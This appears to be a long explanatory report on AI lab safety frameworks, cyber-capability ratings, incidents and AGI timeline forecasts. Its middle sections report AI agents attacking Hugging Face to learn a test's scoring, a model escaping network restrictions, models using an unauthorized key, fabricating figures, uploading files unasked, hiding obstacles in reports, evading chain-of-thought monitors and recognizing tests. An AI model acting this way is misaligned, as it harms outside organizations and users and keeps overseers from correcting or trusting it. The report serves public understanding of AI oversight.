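At this threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Its policy calls this state "eyes on everything". The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports that outsiders review. Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige it to stop developing models. The policy includes stricter measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those alone.

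On 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay to the next model's pretraining, he added a rule aimed at the feedback. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Research on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei called the rule an experiment.

The rule would probably have little effect on the pace. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October, so each was its newest for perhaps five or six weeks. The rule would take away two of those weeks, but researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Its main value would be giving Anthropic time to examine a model before relying on it.

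Outsiders can't easily confirm that Anthropic keeps the rule, because the company decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, makes this point and extends it to the delay in pretraining. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and in its October filing the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors.

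## OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and two days later it began releasing the model. Ten weeks after the rating, Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold. Anthropic's decision depended on a forecast, while OpenAI's concerned an existing model that outsiders could test.

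The framework covers the danger that someone could use a model to attack computer systems and the danger that a model could attack a system nobody told it to attack. By September, models other than Astra had already attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack.

### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies only to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

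A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system is one whose owners have protected it well.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Develop zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal |
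| What OpenAI must do | Have safeguards against misuse before release, and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users intend.

No test score automatically puts a model at either level. A group of senior OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

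### From a precaution in February to Critical in September

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution |
| 7 August | Said it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
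| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |

The framework calls for a "halt", but OpenAI only slowed down. It continued smaller-scale training while it strengthened its security, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The framework allows this because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and OpenAI wrote its new requirements within weeks. The slowdown was still a burden, in part because monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work used.

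OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it in mid-August. On 1 September OpenAI quoted the same Critical criteria as in 2025 and judged its own safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI offered Astra first to selected organizations and then to paying ChatGPT users, but limited help with advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, Astra would refuse ten in a row only 41% of the time (0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, such as software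 that checks for misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these can also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

### Whether Astra fits the definition

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and also found two zero-days. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

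That is strong evidence of ability, but one browser and one operating system may not count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI's summary of its finding also leaves out the phrase "all severity levels". Even GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger model OpenAI released in November, could not break into a fully protected target. The 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

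A strict reader could conclude that OpenAI declared the level early. With a safety threshold, declaring it too early is better than declaring it too late, which would leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

The same tests show mixed progress since September. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But thezvi reports that the security firm Irregular, which tested both models for OpenAI, found no improvement.

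### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models from several developers. One of its tests is a simulated computer network that an attacker can take over only by completing 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version finished them in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version is better. If both had the same 45% chance of success, a gap of at least three successes would still appear about a quarter of the time. But the test shows that a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish. To complete 32 equally difficult steps 30% of the time, a model has to succeed at each one about 96% of the time.

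An attacker doesn't need the model to succeed every time. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Defenders of a real network may notice the first failure, so the attacker could get far fewer attempts.

The Institute also estimates how fast the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. The newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on the Institute's cyber tasks.

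### Agents that attacked real systems

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. After investigating, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

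Nobody had asked the agents to attack the company. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on METR's tasks in a similar way a month earlier, but this time the cheating harmed an outside organization.

OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. But developers often remove some of these protections during tests, because they can't measure how well a model writes exploits if it refuses to write them. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses. Testing dangerous abilities can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use, unless the test environment is secure.

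Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Its models had broken into three real organizations since April during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly, according to the Anadolu Agency. Harmful software from Claude Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

In mid-August, Axios reported, Anthropic was still arguing that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By the end of the month, Anthropic had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

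In another incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past network restrictions and reached the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it has built a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

California has since sued OpenAI. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The incidents may vary greatly in seriousness.

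### Why staying within instructions is a separate property

In one of the less serious incidents, a user asked an unreleased OpenAI model for the names of lakes larger than 5,000,000 square metres. The model worked out the correct answer with a program, but the instructions called for a web source, so it uploaded its own file to the internet without asking in order to cite it. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists this among six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September.

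A benchmark that checked only the list of lakes would give the model full marks. If the model uploaded a file on every attempt, it would also score perfectly on pass^k, which measures consistent success. Neither score would show that the model had done something its user had not authorized.

Training can make this worse because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards strengthens whatever led to a correct result, so a model can learn to take forbidden shortcuts unless the training also penalizes them. Dishonesty can arise in the same way. In another of the six cases, a model used someone else's access key without permission to look for earnings figures, failed to find them, and made them up.

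OpenAI's framework lists several arguments a developer can make that a model won't cause severe harm by itself, including that it lacks the ability and that it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm. A Critical cyber rating removes most of the support for the claim that the model lacks the ability, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model following instructions, along with monitoring and restrictions on what it can access.

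### Conflicting evidence on Astra

OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, both without their usual cyber safeguards, in a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave them the hardest tasks from the original test and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

The UK's AI Security Institute found nearly the opposite with a pre-release version of Astra, whose cyber safeguards OpenAI had also switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, The Next Web reported on 28 September.

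The tests may disagree partly because they count different things. OpenAI counted attempts, while the Institute's figures are for completed attacks, which depend on ability as well:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, they would complete attacks in about 6.3% and 29.2% of runs, respectively. Astra would then be no less obedient than Sol, only better at attacking, though the result would still be worse for the owners of the systems. Astra must have attempted an attack in at least 29.2% of the Institute's runs, so OpenAI's result of zero doesn't hold in every setting.

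OpenAI's own test also can't establish that the true rate is zero. Even with no attempts in 100 tests, it could plausibly be as high as 3%, or 36 agents in a group of 1,200. Six days after publishing *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Better behaviour probably explains much of the difference, but the monitors may also have missed more.

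### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI said the model fell short of what it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It published no figures that would let outsiders judge how bad the problem was. But it gave up a product launch in a competitive market, which makes its explanation more believable than a company's claim that its model is safe.

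OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, including tests of agentic work. However, the model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a problem similar to the second fault OpenAI had found in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause. It also found that the model was easier to trick than its predecessor, so it made the model refuse more high-risk requests.

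GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in a test than in ordinary use, similar scores could hide worse behaviour. thezvi makes this point and thinks OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

The evidence from outside OpenAI is mixed. In a later post, thezvi writes that most of the reactions he collected were negative and that the model often drifts from what users meant. But the research firm SemiAnalysis gave it 37.6% for alignment on GDPx, a benchmark of professional work, about four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. A model that asks permission on such tasks can still misjudge what a user wants from a long programming job.

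Outsiders may soon have better evidence, because OpenAI has agreed to give four independent organizations access to its internal models and systems. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

On 30 November, OpenAI also proposed that all developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each in a series of capability limits. The first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as capability rises, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Pachocki,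 concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model stays within its instructions, so developers would have to show that separately.

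## AI 2027 and the forecasters who disagree with it

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for limits on AI development, largely because they think AI may soon drive its own improvement. Forecasters disagree widely about when that will happen. Their median dates for AI that can do most or all intellectual work (the dates by which they think it has a 50% chance of existing) range from 2027 to 2050. Much of that range comes from different definitions, and much of the rest from disagreement over whether benchmark trends apply to ordinary work.

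AI 2027, published by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, is the best-known forecast of fast AI progress. The group has published its mistakes and every change to its dates, so its reasoning is easier to check than most forecasters'.

### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an invented company, OpenBrain, that uses its own models to speed up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and took advice from more than 100 people.

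| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents can order food or edit a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable and few people use them |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain's models help it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI |
| Mid-2026 | China's government begins to merge its companies' AI research |
| Late 2026 | OpenBrain releases a model ten times cheaper than the last, and AI takes some jobs |
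| March 2027 | AI writes code better than the best engineers, and far faster |
| Mid-2027 | AI reaches human level |
| End of 2027 or early 2028 | Superintelligence |

The story has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which they slow down.

The group thought 2027 was the most likely year, but many readers took it as a firm prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 12% to 2028 and less to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 35%, and the median falls in 2029.

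In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028, and most of the others had later dates. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the story an "80th percentile fast scenario".

### The model behind the dates

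The dates depend on when AI takes over coding at the leading company, because the group expects research to speed up sharply after that. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system whose agents finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not choosing them.

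Their simpler method extends METR's time horizons:

time needed = log₂(horizon needed ÷ horizon now) × doubling time

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Nobody knows how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten years and Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Lifland put the odds that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before at 45%, and Jurkovic put them at 40%.

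The table applies the formula from March 2025, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

The full model also adds time for agents to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracts time because better AI speeds up research along the way. With these adjustments, both forecasters' median was 2027. But as the table shows, the result depends heavily on two choices that nobody could check in 2025. Lifland's range for the horizon needed ran from one month to 1,200 years.

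The other method estimates when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out. Lifland allowed 18 months for AI to handle month-long tasks, six to work without automatic feedback and about seven to become cheap and fast. His smaller additions bring the total to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress.

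Lifland and Jurkovic also allowed for factors outside the models, which gave medians of 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that FutureSearch had added about a year to its modelled date because governments might intervene and AI companies might stumble or have priorities other than coding.

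The code also miscalculated how much AI would speed up research. If AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the model used 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this error made the forecast date for the superhuman coder about nine months too early.

### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%, using data up to July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were averaged.

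The scenario's rapid takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, takes up most of 2027, or roughly months 21 to 32 after publication. If progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would last from month 32 to month 49, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo got the same dates, then delayed them by about a year because they expected spending on computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

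Individual measures varied widely around the average. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, were well behind. METR's 80% time horizon was almost exactly on pace with a typical run of the AI 2027 model, but grew only 66% as fast as the published curve, which was drawn incorrectly.

AI Futures Project considers AI 2027's early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and its mid-2026 chapter on China less accurate. It found no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, although the predicted six-month gap between Chinese and American models was about right.

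Forecasters who grade their own predictions can be too generous, for instance in choosing which measures to count. The group removed some older predictions from the August comparison, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been too optimistic. But it publishes the spreadsheet behind its grades, so anyone can recalculate them.

### Each change of date

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, going back to 2018. Both use AGI to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call top-expert-dominating AI.

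| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The model behind *AI 2027*, which lengthened Kokotajlo's date and shortened Lifland's |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario, and early results from a new model |
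| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. It attributes much of that change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

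In April, the group began moving its dates earlier again. By then it was forecasting the arrival of an automated coder, which it defines as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

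The August update changed the dates only slightly, but the group added two more ways of calculating them. One extends the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other the trend in AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident, although he had chosen the inputs to all of them.

Other people's forecasts moved in much the same way. Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that timelines across the field shortened in early 2025, after o1 and o3, then lengthened later that year to beyond where they had started.

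### The November update

METR's 5 November report on Anthropic implied that AI had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define that as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

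They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only runs of their own model that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

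The dates agree fairly well, but they rest on overlapping evidence, mostly from METR's report or Anthropic itself. If METR's estimate is too high because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, several of the dates would have to change too. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

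Lifland and colleagues also could not determine why their model had been wrong. They discuss several possible explanations but call their analysis highly preliminary. The February date comes from the same model with its unsuccessful runs removed, so it deserves less confidence than a date from a model that had predicted 1.7 in advance.

The group calculates that AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of the scenario, though in August it was one of the measures furthest behind. Either research sped up a great deal in three months, or the group's earlier estimates were too low. METR's range was too wide to support a lead as exact as five months.

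These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Since the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused or delayed some of their largest projects. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasts will be harder to score, because the group can fairly say that this assumption didn't hold.

### What the later dates refer to

Polls of experts and the public give much later dates, mostly for more demanding kinds of AI.

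| Who | What the date refers to | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
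| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

About 1,800 people had answered the question on weakly general AI at Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. That question requires one system that can pass a set of tests, including a Turing test, the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and an old video game. The question on general AI also requires physical work, such as assembling a complicated model car. The four-year gap between the two dates therefore depends partly on robotics, which matters little for a superhuman AI researcher.

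The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from experts and from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Its dates are also conditional. The expert panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. This implies about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the panel's unconditional median is later than 2050.

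A forecast can depend more on how the question is worded than on who answers it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave 2047 as the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The two questions describe nearly the same world, so respondents probably imagined it differently when asked about jobs.

The Metaculus figures date from July and the Institute's from a survey in April and May. Both predate METR's report on Anthropic, so they can't show whether that report would persuade a wider group.

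### People who expect research to speed up soon

Cotra called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. She thinks it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, including the AI 2027 team. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She had put the chance of near-full automation of AI research in 2026 at only 10%, and the chance of AI that outperforms top experts that year at 5%.

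Ryan Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, had expected much less. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025, he gave powerful AI, which he defined more precisely than Anthropic had, about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. He still gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

Greenblatt later estimated that AI made research staff at AI companies 1.7 times as productive, a figure the AI Futures Project cited in August. Under Cotra's assumptions, that would make the discovery of better algorithms 1.3 times as fast (√1.7) and overall progress about 1.15 times as fast. Cotra estimates that AI makes staff about 10 times as productive. The two disagree mainly about how much AI already helps each researcher, which companies could measure better than they have.

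Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, moved his most likely date for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he was persuaded by the recent results in mathematics and a new test called TasteVal. The test covers eight tasks from AI development and compares models with 24 human experts on designing experiments and interpreting the results. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. But TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose which problem to work on, something OpenAI's staff say their agents do poorly.

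In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two, as it automates AI research the way it has begun to automate mathematics. Christiano, who was speaking for himself, used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people are overreacting. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

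### The case for later dates

Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that much of the recent progress came from letting models use more computing power for each answer. A company can increase a model's thinking time tenfold only a few times before an answer costs more than it is worth.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. If this training takes 1% of a company's computing power, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%, so the company can do it quickly. Once it takes half, another tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much computing power in total. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's supply of chips.

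The best guess in the post was that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no slowdown yet. The post also predicted that AI would double the pace of research inside companies only when models had horizons of about six months, perhaps in early 2028. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI may already have doubled the pace of research there, with much shorter horizons.

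Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, doubt that language models can reach general intelligence. LeCun calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). In September, Marcus disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. If they are right, rising benchmark scores can't predict when AGI will arrive, because someone would first have to invent a different kind of system. Existing systems could still have large effects, though, and AI that speeds up research might help people find a new approach.

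Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects current methods to bring progress, but slowly. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. When Patel asked what the bottleneck was, he replied, "Actually making it work." The agents of 2026 work much better than those he described, but they still succeed on fewer than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

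In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the products built with them and from the time organizations need to change how they work. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign them. On this view, a model could pass every benchmark in 2027 and still affect most workplaces slowly. The small rise in software releases after programmers adopted agents fits this account.

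Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast mostly concerns the economy, while Kokotajlo's concerns research inside a few companies, where the developers of a tool can adopt it the same day. Both could be right for a year or two. In November 2025, AI Futures Project published a post on the common ground between the two essays. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens after AI automates research, because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superhuman research ability would quickly lead to control over the rest of the world.

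### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked, but some of the same people have made shorter ones.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Survey of forecasters: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: first AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
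| AI Futures Project, August 2026: AI speeds up progress at least 1.7 times by November | Under 4% | About 1.7, if METR is right |

The surveyed forecasters overestimated progress on a software benchmark and underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The Forecasting Research Institute has also concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This record gives some reason to move the experts' dates earlier, but forecasting next year's test scores well doesn't show that someone can predict when AGI will arrive.

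Elon Musk's April 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than the smartest human within two years was wrong on any ordinary reading. Anthropic's late-2026 date for powerful AI is close, and the company has not claimed to have it. Greenblatt's 6% estimate for early 2027 looks reasonable so far.

### How long until a working year

A worked example shows how much a forecast can change with its starting point and doubling time. The target is 2,000 hours, a working year, which is the horizon Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder would need at 80% success.

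One possible starting point is 40 hours in September 2026, the top of Benjamin Todd's estimate for the best available models. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes 5.6 doublings, which would take until mid-2028 at 3.6 months each, or until about the end of 2029 at seven months each, METR's original estimate.

The other starting point is Naam's estimate for real work at OpenAI, 16 minutes in October 2026. That is 12.9 doublings short of the target, which would be reached in August 2030 at the faster rate and in spring 2034 at the slower one.

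Todd inferred the 40 hours from Anthropic's capability index; METR did not measure them. In the spring, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Five months of growth at METR's rate would raise that to about 42 hours, so Todd's estimate is plausible, but the 16 hours is only a lower limit and gives the estimate weak support.

The two starting points also use different success rates, 80% for the 16 minutes and apparently 50% for the 40 hours. The table adds two more estimates to allow a fair comparison. Naam's conversion from the Epoch index gives about nine hours at 80% on benchmark tasks, and a curve fitted to OpenAI's published rates gives 2 hours 13 minutes at 50% on real work.

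| Starting point, autumn 2026 | Success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks, 40 hours | 50% | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 |
| Benchmark tasks, 9 hours | 80% | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| Real work at OpenAI, 2 hours 13 minutes | 50% | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| Real work at OpenAI, 16 minutes | 80% | August 2030 | Spring 2034 |

At the faster doubling rate, replacing benchmark tasks with real work delays the target by 15 to 18 months, and requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays it by 8 to 11 months. A slower doubling rate has a larger effect than either, adding 18 to 48 months.

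The table assumes that real-work horizons grow as fast as benchmark horizons, which Naam disputes. On the curves fitted to OpenAI's rates, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. At that pace it would double about every two years and reach 2,000 hours in the early 2050s. Two rough points can't support a 25-year forecast, but the date depends heavily on whether the slow growth continues.

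The AI Futures Project instead expects each doubling to take less time, because better AI should speed up the research that lengthens the horizon. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time, a nine-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028 instead of early 2029, and a 16-minute horizon would reach it around the beginning of 2029. OpenAI's success rates for the next few months should show which way the real-work horizon is going, if the company accounts for changes in the tasks its researchers delegate.
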